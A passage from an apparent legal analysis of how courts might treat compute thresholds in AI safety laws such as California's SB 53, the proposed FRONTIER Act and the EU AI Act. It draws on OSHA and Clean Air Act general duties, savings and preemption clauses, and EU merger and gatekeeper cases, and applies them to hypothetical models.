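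Under an AI statute with a similar general duty, Model D's developer would have a weaker defence than General Dynamics, because nothing on its list concerns self-harm. If the list did require a self-harm test, the developer's knowledge would matter more. The developer could normally rely on a pass, but not if its staff knew that the test used short conversations and that the danger appeared only in long ones.

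### Does the knowledge rule reward ignorance?

OSHA still follows the 1987 decision. Under its *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors may consider a general duty citation where a standard is inadequate, but only if the employer actually knew that it was. In the manual's example, OSHA's limit for a substance is 15 parts per million and a recognized professional limit is 3. An employer whose workers are exposed to 10 parts per million could face a citation if the evidence shows that this level is likely to cause death or serious harm and the employer knew that OSHA's limit was too high. Labor Department lawyers must review such a case before OSHA issues the citation.

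The parties may disagree about who has to prove knowledge. Under the manual, OSHA must prove it. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* describes compliance as an affirmative defence, so the employer must prove either that the standard was adequate or that it did not know the standard was inadequate. The answer might decide the case with Model D, because most of the evidence would be in the developer's own test results and messages.

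The knowledge rule protects a company that relied in good faith on a threshold the government chose, but it also gives companies a reason not to investigate hazards. A developer that suspects its model is dangerously persuasive could skip the experiment that would confirm it. This incentive is weaker where no standard covers the hazard, because OSHA can then rely on what the employer's industry knows. An AI law can also reduce the incentive by requiring the tests.

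### Ammonia below the threshold

The Clean Air Act, the statute at issue in *Utility Air*, combines a quantity threshold with a general duty in its rules on chemical accidents. A site that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical must run a detailed prevention programme and file a risk-management plan. The threshold for ammonia, a common refrigerant, is 10,000 pounds, according to EPA's *Arizona Company to Pay $182K Penalty to Settle Clean Air Act Claims*. But section 112(r)(1) requires anyone who handles an extremely hazardous substance to identify the dangers of a release, maintain a safe facility and limit the consequences of an accident.

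EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020) answers the argument that Model A's developer makes. The agency says the general duty still applies to a company that has reduced its stock below the threshold and believes it has reduced its risk, because the duty covers these substances "in any amount".

The EPA also enforces this position. In December 2023, it announced settlements with the operators of two sites in Rhode Island (EPA 2023). A Pepsi bottling plant used about 5,800 pounds of ammonia, 42 percent below the threshold. Inspectors found inadequate leak alarms and relief valves that could spray ammonia at people. Its operators agreed to pay $96,852 and to audit that plant and 13 others. Seafreeze, a fish processor, had about 8,700 pounds, 13 percent below the threshold, which is proportionally closer than Model A is to 10^26. It had had three small leaks in six months and agreed to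 pay $122,622.

The general duty can also apply alongside the detailed rules. The EPA's settlement with Jasper Wyman covered both violations of the risk-management rules and a general duty claim over one refrigeration system with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia. In New England, the EPA has asked smaller ammonia sites whether they have reviewed their hazards, and it offers reduced penalties to those that have not but agree to do so.

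Companies that settle do not test the agency's reading in court. American Acryl contested a charge before a judge within EPA, who issued an order in 2011 (*In the Matter of American Acryl, N.A., L.L.C*). An explosion at a Texas plant had destroyed a tank of toluene, which has no threshold because it is not on the Clean Air Act list. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it had not recognized the danger and that toluene was not extremely hazardous.

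The judge refused. The clause expressly covers unlisted substances, and what similar companies knew also mattered, because a defence based on the company's own ignorance could "reward intentional ignorance". The judge also declined to rule that toluene was extremely hazardous before anyone had established how much of it the plant held, so quantity remained relevant as evidence of danger even without a threshold. The judge left open whether the clause was too vague to apply to this accident.

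A general AI duty like the Clean Air Act's would cover Models A and C, and a court could treat training compute as one piece of evidence about their danger. Compute would be weaker evidence than the weight of an ammonia stock, because a larger stock of the same chemical can usually release more gas, whereas Model C matches models trained with far more compute. The Clean Air Act duty applies only to people who handle dangerous substances. A capability test could similarly limit an AI duty so that it doesn't cover harmless models.

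### Compliance as evidence of care

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats breaking a safety statute differently from obeying one. Under section 14, someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. Under section 16, obeying a statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have done more, unless the extra precaution would itself have broken a statute.

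The difference makes sense because most safety statutes set a minimum for ordinary conditions. Driving at 80 where the limit is 65 falls below that minimum, but a driver who obeys the limit by doing 64 in thick fog may still be careless.

Compliance should help a defendant more when the rule closely addressed the precaution in dispute. SB 53's list of risks does not include self-harm, so complying with the law shows almost nothing about whether Model D's developer took enough care over that risk. Compliance would be better evidence if somebody used Model D to make a biological weapon, which is on the list. Even then, it would be limited evidence, because the developer chose its own capability thresholds and no official approved them.

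Model A's developer cannot offer even this evidence. It has not complied with SB 53's safety duties, because they never applied to it.

The rule on violations could cause more trouble for developers above the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer ignored a cyberattack safeguard promised in its framework, and an attack of the kind SB 53 covers then harmed a hospital, the hospital could argue that the developer violated the statute and was therefore negligent. The developer would answer that the legislature did not choose the safeguard, and that a company's own document should not set the standard of care. Courts have not settled this question for frameworks of this kind.

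### The case for a stronger defence

According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, some critics have urged courts and legislatures to give regulatory compliance more weight in suits over defective products, but the drafters of the Restatement on products liability declined to do so.

Their best argument is that an agency is better placed than a jury to weigh the risks. An agency can compare a product's benefits to all its users with the harm it does to a few, while a jury sees one injured person and judges the product after the injury has happened. Juries in different states may also demand different precautions, and a company worried about meeting all their demands may withhold a useful product. Michigan adopted a strong version of the defence in 1995, when it shielded makers of federally approved drugs from most product-liability suits, but it voted to repeal that protection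 in 2023.

Opponents reply that standards become outdated and that agencies depend on companies for much of their information. A complete defence would also remove a company's reason to act on a danger that only it knows about, as in the case of Model D.

Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, notes that many scholars consider the law on statutes and negligence muddled, and blames a mistaken focus on the purpose of each statute. For AI, it may be more useful to ask whether a public body has made the safety decision that the injured person challenges. The defence of having complied with the rules is strongest for a product that an agency has examined and approved. It is weak under SB 53, where the state receives documents but does not approve models. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, outside verifiers would judge the largest developers' safeguards, so those developers would have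 a stronger defence, at least for the risks the verifiers had reviewed.

### Deemed compliance in SB 53

A legislature can also let compliance with one set of rules count as compliance with another. California does this in SB 53 for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standards instead.

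Suppose the office designates federal guidance that asks developers to report incidents to a federal agency within ten days. A developer that declares that it will follow the guidance and reports on the ninth day has complied with California's incident section, even if it sends California nothing. If it reports on the twelfth day, it has violated SB 53, although California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. Its declaration makes the voluntary guidance enforceable under state law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

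This arrangement has firmer legal support than OSHA's regulation did in *General Dynamics*, because the legislature itself authorized the substitution. But it covers only the section on incidents, and the developer counts as complying with that section only "to the extent that" it meets the federal standards. The developer must still follow its framework and take whatever care negligence law requires.

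Under a second clause, a developer can meet the requirement to publish certain facts about a new model by including them in a larger document, such as a system card, which is the developer's public description of the model and its tests. Publishing the card does not establish that the model is safe.

The EU's Digital Omnibus contains a similarly limited clause. The European Parliament and Council added Article 42(3) to the AI Act. Under this article, certain high-risk AI systems count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. These systems must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

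### Compliant but dangerous systems in the EU

Article 82 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component in certain products. If a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove that risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

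If hiring software meets every requirement but an authority finds that it marks down applicants who stammer in video interviews, the company cannot avoid a corrective order by proving that it complied. Compliance still helps the company, because Article 82 provides for correcting the danger without making past conduct a violation. In *General Dynamics*, by contrast, OSHA had to prove a violation to make the employer change its practices.

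Article 82 would apply to Model D only if somebody built the model into a high-risk system. The Digital Omnibus has also postponed the obligations for those systems, so national authorities will have few occasions to use the article for now.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The text does not require it to find a violation first. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request.

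If Model D's persuasion counts as a systemic risk, its provider could therefore face such a request even after following the Code of Practice in full. The Commission would often allege a violation as well, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and a serious remaining danger suggests the provider has not done enough. The provider can also offer commitments. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a declaration gives the provider more certainty than following the Code does.

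Staying below 10^25 operations protects Model C's provider more than following the Code protects Model D's. The power in Article 92 to evaluate a model for systemic risks refers to models already in the systemic-risk class, so the Commission would probably have to designate Model C as a systemic-risk model before demanding that its provider reduce such a risk.

### Applying the precedents to AI statutes

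SB 53 has no free-standing general duty like those in section 5(a)(1) and section 112(r)(1). California's attorney general therefore cannot use *General Dynamics* or the ammonia cases to bring an SB 53 claim over Model A, or over the danger that Model D's list omits. These precedents are more useful in a negligence suit, because negligence law already imposes a general duty and SB 53 leaves it in place. They support the hospital's argument that a paperwork threshold is weak evidence of how much care a dangerous activity requires.

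Even if a state enacted a general AI duty, part of the reasoning in *General Dynamics* might not apply. In that case, Congress wrote the general duty and an agency wrote the exposure limit, so the court could rely on the rule that a statute outranks a regulation. In an AI statute, the legislature would probably write both the duty and the 10^26 threshold, so neither would outrank the other, and a court would have to rely on the text and on canons such as the one in *RadLAX*. The finding in *General Dynamics* that Congress imposed two separate duties would still be a helpful comparison if the AI statute had a similar structure.

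The danger also leads to injury in a different way. An employer controls the workplace, and OSHA's general duty protects only that employer's employees. With Model A, people are hurt when a criminal uses the model against a stranger. The hospital would have to show that the developer could foresee this misuse and that a practical safeguard would have made the attack less likely. That would be harder to show if the attacker had downloaded the model and removed its safeguards.

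Chemical companies can also consult established industry codes, which the EPA tells them to follow in its fact sheet. AI developers have fewer settled practices, so it is harder to determine what a careful developer would have done. The frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish may gradually establish such practices. If most of these developers commit to blocking expert-level help with cyberattacks, the hospital could cite those commitments as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even against Model A's developer.

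## What does a savings clause preserve?

The hospital's suit over Model A relies on negligence law. Section 5(c) of SB 53, a savings clause, confirms that the act leaves that law in place. American courts enforce savings clauses, but they do not let one create a new claim or defeat the statute that contains it. A California clause also cannot stop Congress from overriding the hospital's claim, because valid federal law prevails over state law.

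### Clauses that are easy to confuse

Lawyers use "savings clause" loosely for several kinds of provision with different effects.

| What the clause does | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves other law | SB 53, section 5(c) | An injured person can still sue for negligence |
| Makes duties cumulative | FRONTIER Act bill, section 6 | The largest developers also owe the duties of the smaller tiers |
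| Sets priority | "Notwithstanding" in SB 53's whistleblower chapter | An order protecting a whistleblower stays in force during an appeal |
| Limits preemption | FRONTIER Act bill, section 9(c) | States keep general laws that do not target AI developers |

A cumulative clause requires a developer to meet all of its duties. This works well when the duties overlap, since the developer can file a report and also exercise care, but it does not help when they contradict each other, because the developer still cannot obey both.

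A priority clause establishes which of two conflicting provisions prevails. A rule that applies "notwithstanding" section X overrides that section, while a rule that is "subject to" section X yields to it. Under section 916 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, an appeal usually suspends a trial court's order. SB 53 makes an exception, "notwithstanding" that section, for injunctions that protect whistleblowers. If a frontier developer fires a safety tester for reporting a danger and a judge orders the company to reinstate her, it must take her back even while it appeals.

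### Section 5(c) of SB 53

Under Section 5(c) of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the act's duties are cumulative with duties under other law, and the act does not relieve "any party" of those other duties or limit rights or remedies under "existing law".

The words "any party" help the hospital most. SB 53 imposes no safety duties on Model A's developer, so there are none to add to its duties under other law. But a "party" need not be a frontier developer, so the developer of a smaller model cannot use the act to escape a duty of care it already had.

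Section 5(c) preserves consumer-protection claims in the same way. If the developer falsely advertised Model A as useless to hackers, a business that paid for access because of that promise could still sue under California's false-advertising law.

None of this gives the hospital a claim it lacked before SB 53. A California court might decide that the developer had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal, or that the attack would have succeeded without Model A. Section 5(c) would not change either result, because it preserves negligence law, including its limits.

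The developer might also argue that nobody had won a suit like this when SB 53 passed, so the hospital's remedy was not part of "existing law". The hospital would answer that California's Civil Code has contained a general duty of ordinary care since 1872, and that applying that duty to a new product does not create a new right. The hospital has the better argument, since courts have long applied negligence law to products that did not exist when the law was written.

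Section 5(c) concerns "other law", so it cannot settle a conflict between two provisions of SB 53. Suppose a large developer's tests show that criminals can easily get past its model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The act lets the developer redact that finding from its published report to protect public safety. But it also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the report may give a false impression without the redacted passage. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions by other means. It could start with the act's requirement that the developer describe the character of each redaction and justify it, which would warn readers that the report omits something about the safeguards.

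The subsections next to 5(c) deal with federal and local government. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, or that federal law preempts it. The act also overrides recent local rules. Read literally, that override would not stop San Francisco from regulating Model A's developer, because the company is not a frontier developer. To block such a local rule, the company would have to argue that the state had implicitly taken over the whole subject.

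New York and Illinois based their laws on California's, but their courts would apply their own states' wording. That wording is unlikely to decide the case for Model A, because the presumption that a statute leaves judge-made law in place would help to preserve a negligence claim even without a savings clause. A narrow savings clause would matter more in a suit against a developer above the threshold, because the developer could argue that the legislature had replaced a vague duty with a detailed list. A provision that only the attorney general may enforce the act does not change this analysis, because a negligence suit does not enforce the act.

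### When courts cut a savings clause short

In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), a reseller of long-distance service claimed that AT&T had promised better billing and faster installation than it delivered. Federal law required AT&T to file its terms with a regulator and apply them to every customer, and the filed terms did not include these promises. The reseller sued under state contract and tort law and cited a clause in the federal Communications Act that preserved existing remedies "at common law or by statute".

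The US Supreme Court ruled for AT&T. It reasoned that if customers could enforce private promises, the filed terms would no longer be the same for everyone, and the savings clause would undo the act's central rule. The Court said that an act "cannot be held to destroy itself", quoting a 1907 railway case.

Section 5(c) would meet the same limit if a customer's contract required a developer to keep quiet about security failures. A court would be very unlikely to award the customer damages for the developer's report of a critical safety incident to the state, which the same act requires, even though section 5(c), read literally, does not relieve the developer of its contractual duty. The legislature made an exception for federal contracts but not for private ones, which strengthens this conclusion. The hospital's claim over Model A does not conflict with the act, because taking care with a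 smaller model does not interfere with anything SB 53 requires.

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) applied a similar limit to a federal safety rule. Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda hit a tree, and she sued because the car had no driver's airbag. The federal standard then required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in only some of their cars. Under the federal statute, complying with a standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

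The Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four. It accepted that the savings clause kept her suit outside the statute's express preemption clause. But federal law also ordinarily preempts state law that obstructs a federal purpose, and the Court held that the savings clause left that rule in place. Regulators had deliberately sought a mixture of restraints, introduced gradually, so that the public would accept them and engineers could learn which worked best. A state-law duty to install airbags in every car would have prevented that.

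Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over another choice in the same standard, which let manufacturers fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in certain rear seats. Thanh Williamson died in a seat with only a lap belt, and her family sued. The regulators had left the choice open mainly because shoulder belts for those seats did not seem worth their cost. The Court held without dissent that saving that cost was not a purpose a jury's verdict would obstruct, since cost plays some part in almost every decision not to require more.

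An AI developer that relies on a federal option would therefore have to show why the government allowed that option. The developer could cite *Geier* if officials wanted companies to try several safeguards before settling on one. If officials only thought that a stricter rule would cost too much, *Williamson* would support the injured person's claim.

### Does a threshold amount to a decision against regulation?

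Model A's developer could try to extend *Geier* from options that federal law gives companies to matters that federal law leaves out. It would argue that a federal law that applies only from 10^26 operations reflects a decision to leave smaller models unregulated. The main obstacle to this argument is *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002).

Jeanne Sprietsma died after she fell from a motorboat and its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the motor's manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied whether to require guards and decided in 1990 not to, because the accident data did not support a general requirement. The manufacturer argued that this decision blocked the suit.

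The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a federal decision not to regulate does not displace state law unless the federal government also decided that nobody should regulate. The Coast Guard had found no propeller guard that suited every kind of boat. A jury could accept that finding and still conclude that the motor on this particular boat should have had one. The federal boat-safety statute's savings clause also supported this result.

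Most compute thresholds look like the Coast Guard's decision. A legislature may choose 10^26 operations because it cannot write sensible rules for thousands of smaller models, while a jury decides only whether Model A's developer should have limited the model's help with cyberattacks. The comparison is especially close for SB 53, although the hospital's suit under California law raises no question of federal preemption. In SB 53's findings, the legislature anticipates danger from smaller developers' models, so the threshold cannot be a finding that those models are safe.

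The FRONTIER Act bill gives developers a slightly better argument, because the official who can raise its threshold must judge which models are dangerous. Suppose the official raises the number to 5 × 10^26 and publishes a finding that models below it are harmless. A developer at 3 × 10^26 could argue that a verdict against it contradicts federal policy. But a general finding about models of that size would not prove that a particular model was safe. The developer would have a stronger case if the official had said that smaller companies should face no further safety duties, so that they could compete with the leaders. Model A could not benefit from either finding, because the official has no power over the line below 10^26.

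### What the FRONTIER Act bill would displace

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas section 9 covers: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and reports of safety incidents to governments.

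The word "new" is hard to apply to SB 53, whose duties have applied since January 2026. California could argue that the bill only prevents states from adding to existing obligations like these. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section is aimed at. The ban on enforcing state requirements would also achieve little if it didn't cover any existing law. A court would probably take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties, though a judge who gives little weight to sponsors' explanations might side with California.

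Section 9(c) preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers. Negligence law applies to surgeons and lorry drivers as much as to AI companies, so the hospital's claim should survive. Section 5 supports this reading. It makes licensed outside verifiers immune from suits over catastrophic risks in the models they assess, except where their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The drafters could have given developers a similar immunity from negligence claims, but they did not.

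Section 9(c) still leaves room for some federal defences. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only section 9. A very large developer whose verifier had approved its safeguards might cite *Geier* and argue that the bill balances a model's benefits against its risks, and that a jury that required stronger safeguards would upset that balance. The injured person would reply that approval shows only that the safeguards met a federal minimum. The bill does not settle this dispute. Model A's developer could not raise this defence, because no verifier would have assessed its model.

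A state law written for Model A would be more vulnerable to preemption than the hospital's suit. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 and required Model A's developer to publish a safety framework. The bill's duties start above 10^26, but section 9 defines an AI developer as an entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum compute. If preemption follows that definition, the bill would block California's rule for Model A without replacing it with a federal one.

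California could reply that the bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from frontier models. A framework for Model A would then not address catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, and the parts of section 9 on disclosure and audits would not apply to it. The developer would point out that the drafters wrote "AI model" throughout section 9 when the defined term "frontier model" was available. California's position is weaker on incident reports, because that part of the section covers safety and security incidents involving "an AI model" and does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The state would have to rely mostly on the heading, which refers to "frontier AI".

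A state could require Model D's developer to report cases in which the model encouraged children to harm themselves, because section 9(c) preserves laws that protect minors. Oddly, the same duty might be void for cases with adult victims.

The bill seems to leave states free to impose a direct duty of care. New York's abandoned ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not in itself require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so a new version of it would probably fall outside section 9. A state could apply such a ban to Model A. States would therefore lose the power to impose those three requirements but keep the stricter power to prohibit a release, a result the industry might not have expected from a preemption clause.

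Section 6, headed "Cumulative obligations", requires a very large developer to meet the duties of the lower tiers as well as its own, so the developer needs both the yearly compliance audit and the continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. Unlike SB 53's section 5(c), section 6 does not mention duties under other laws, so it does not affect them.

### "Specifically regulating" in the June draft

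The FRONTIER Act's two sponsors had earlier released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. Its preemption clause covered a broader subject than the FRONTIER Act's but for less time. States could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

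The dispute over this draft was about the word "specifically". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and places it between two familiar ones. A clause covering laws "relating to" AI would displace any law connected to AI. The federal law on spam email displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, and a court can identify those laws by reading them. Bullock expects courts to treat "specifically regulating" as a test of what a law does in practice, whatever its drafters call it.

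Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) in support. Federal law prevented states from adding to the rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses selling pork, because it effectively regulated how they handled such pigs. By the same reasoning, a state that banned the use of chatbots unless their makers had trained them in a certain way would be regulating development.

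The draft defined development as a developer's acts before deployment, including training, evaluation and the decision whether a model was safe enough to release. Bullock therefore thought the draft would almost certainly displace several state laws, including a Texas law against developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace chatbot laws that companies could satisfy only by changing how they train their models. DLA Piper thought the draft would not displace laws on companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found such laws easier to preserve if they regulate how companies offer a chatbot than if they require changes before release.

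Bullock's reading is plausible for laws that leave a company no choice but to retrain its model. It is less plausible for other laws, because the meat statute had broader wording and the word "specifically" must exclude something. Either way, a state rule for Model A's training would have been at risk, because the clause covered any AI model, while the federal duties applied only above 10^26.

Bullock would have accepted preemption if federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replaced state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act bill moved towards this by listing those subjects, but it dropped the three-year limit.

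### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption reply that a developer trains one model for the whole country. The sponsors of the June draft argued, in an article quoted by DLA Piper, that protections should not depend on a person's zip code. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House similarly called AI development inherently interstate and proposed to stop states from regulating it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

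*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, warned at a December 1 debate that states may define AI products differently and that smaller companies would bear the heaviest costs. Compute thresholds could create this problem. If one state set its threshold at 10^26 operations, another set it at 5 × 10^25 and a third counted the computing used to generate training text, a developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 would need three legal opinions before starting.

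The argument is weaker for the laws already enacted. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that total covers AI laws of every kind. The three state frontier AI laws follow the same template, and differences such as their reporting deadlines cost a company with $500 million in revenue very little.

At the same debate, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to a three-year ban on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption clause never expires. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

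The White House framework would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. This proposal threatens the hospital's claim over Model A more than either bill does. If Congress enacted it and courts treated damages as a penalty, the developer could defeat the claim without making any argument about compute.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

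Congress has passed no statute displacing the state frontier laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt some state AI laws.

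These measures pressure states but do not repeal state laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but a court must still find that a federal statute, a valid regulation or a constitutional rule overrides the state law. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

The politics have also shifted. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to prohibit preemption of state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. In June, Jung had argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would need support from both parties.

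Thresholds make it hard to decide which state laws are protective enough to survive under Trahan's revision. A state law that applies from 5 × 10^25 operations but requires no audit protects the public more than the bill does against Model A, but less against a model at 3 × 10^26. A court comparing the two laws as a whole might strike down the state law, while a court comparing them model by model would keep it for Model A. The revised bill will have to specify which comparison courts should make.

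## How do EU courts treat numerical thresholds?

When an authority's power to act depends on a numerical threshold, EU courts hold the authority to that threshold, but they let a separate general prohibition apply to cases below it. Similarly, in the United States, Model A's developer has no safety duties under SB 53 but can still be sued for negligence. The EU cases concern mergers and online platforms, since no EU court appears to have ruled on the AI Act's compute threshold yet.

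### How EU courts read a law

A company that challenges a European Commission decision usually starts in the General Court. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, hears appeals on points of law and answers questions from national courts. An independent adviser called an advocate general often publishes an opinion before the Court of Justice rules. Neither court publishes dissents, so Krishnakumar's study of duelling canons in the US Supreme Court could not be repeated there.

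EU courts read a provision's wording together with its context and purpose, even when the wording seems clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research organisation Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), quotes this as the Court of Justice's settled rule. American textualists normally consider purpose only if the wording is unclear.

EU courts also interpret thresholds in light of general principles of EU law. The principle of effectiveness favours a reading that lets a law achieve its aim, which could help a regulator apply the law to a dangerous model just below a threshold. Legal certainty requires that people can foresee their obligations, which favours applying the threshold as written. Proportionality limits the burden on companies. These principles rank above ordinary legislation, so a company can also use them to challenge the threshold itself.

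EU judges routinely cite a law's recitals, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's articles. California courts limit the uncodified findings in SB 53 in much the same way.

American courts interpret one official text, while the AI Act has 24 equally authentic language versions. The figure 10^25 is the same in all of them, but the wording around it has to be translated. A pending case about Facebook shows how judges handle different language versions. Facebook's registration page promised that the service "is and remains free", and German courts rejected a consumer group's complaint because users pay no money. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), Advocate General Medina advised in November that handing over personal data for commercial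 use can also be payment, and that judges must read the language versions in light of the law's context and objectives.

EU courts also apply the principle that a specific provision prevails over a general one, but a specific provision cannot override a rule of higher rank. An EU regulation therefore cannot override the EU treaties, however detailed it is.

### Illumina and the merger below every threshold

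In September 2020 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to buy Grail, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. EU merger law requires companies to notify the Commission of deals above certain turnover thresholds. Grail had no turnover, so the deal fell below those thresholds and every national one.

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine "any concentration" below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between them and threatens competition. After receiving a complaint about the Illumina-Grail merger, the Commission invited such requests. France made one, joined by Greece, Belgium, Norway, Iceland and the Netherlands, although none of their authorities could have examined the deal under its own law. The General Court approved this use of Article 22 in 2022. In September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment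 and annulled the Commission's decisions (Court of Justice of the EU, *Illumina-Grail merger*, 2024).

Commentators differ on how much the wording helped the Commission. The law professor Torralba Mendiola (2024) writes in *Who controls concentrations without a European dimension?* that the text supported the Commission but the history, context and purpose did not. According to ICC Sweden's *Illumina judgment and implications* (2024), the Court found the wording inconclusive. On either account, the word "any" did not settle the case. It did not settle *Utility Air* either, where the US Supreme Court read "any air pollutant" narrowly.

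The Court found that Article 22 mainly aimed to help countries without their own merger control and to spare companies from separate reviews in several countries. Nobody had shown that the legislature also meant the article as a "corrective mechanism" for harmful deals that turnover thresholds miss. Companies must be able to determine easily whether a deal needs examination and by whom. The Commission had suggested that they could informally notify every national authority, but the Court thought this would defeat the aim of an efficient system.

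The Court also relied on institutional balance, the principle that each EU institution must stay within the powers the treaties give it. It held that the need for effective control could not extend the regulation's scope. If the thresholds let too many harmful deals through, the legislature could revise them or add a "safeguard mechanism" (quoted from the judgment in Stibbe's *Killing three birds with one stone*). The ruling came too late to save the deal, because Illumina had divested Grail in June 2024 after litigation in the United States.

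### Towercast and the general ban

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position and sets no turnover threshold. In *Towercast* (2023), the Court of Justice decided whether that prohibition could apply to a merger too small for merger control.

TDF, a French company that transmits television signals, bought its competitor Itas. Another competitor, Towercast, complained that the purchase was an abuse of dominance. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Towercast Judgment*, the French competition authority rejected the complaint because the deal was below the EU and French thresholds. A Paris appeal court then asked the Court of Justice whether the Merger Regulation, which by its terms is the only regulation that applies to mergers, ruled out applying Article 102.

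The Court held that it did not. As Wiersholm's *Towercast* explains, Article 102 has direct effect, so people can rely on it before national authorities and courts without further legislation. The regulation could not remove that effect, because the treaty outranks it.

Towercast still had to prove an abuse. The Court required that the purchase impede competition so seriously that only companies dependent on the dominant one would remain. Strengthening a dominant position was not enough by itself. A merger below the thresholds could therefore still be unlawful, but not merely because a larger one would have needed approval.

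The specific regime may have more force once an authority has examined the deal. Bird & Bird's *Something old, something new, something borrowed* reports that Advocate General Kokott would in principle have ruled out applying Article 102 to mergers that an authority had already approved. The judgment does not address that case, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Court of Justice Resurrects an Old Tool*. Kokott's distinction is sensible because an authority has already made a decision about an approved merger, but not about one below the threshold.

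The Belgian authority relied on *Towercast* to open an investigation less than a week after the judgment. Clifford Chance (2023) warned that such cases could reach deals that closed years earlier. The Court of Justice referred to *Towercast* in *Illumina*, so it evidently saw no contradiction between refusing the Commission jurisdiction under one law and letting a national authority enforce another.

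### TikTok's attempt to rebut a presumption

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that control access to important online services. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. The law presumes that a company meets these criteria if it reaches certain thresholds. These include a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, sustained for three years.

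ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, exceeded the market-value threshold but not the turnover threshold, and TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022. The company argued that its value came mainly from China and that TikTok's users also used other social networks. The Commission rejected these arguments and designated it a gatekeeper in September 2023.

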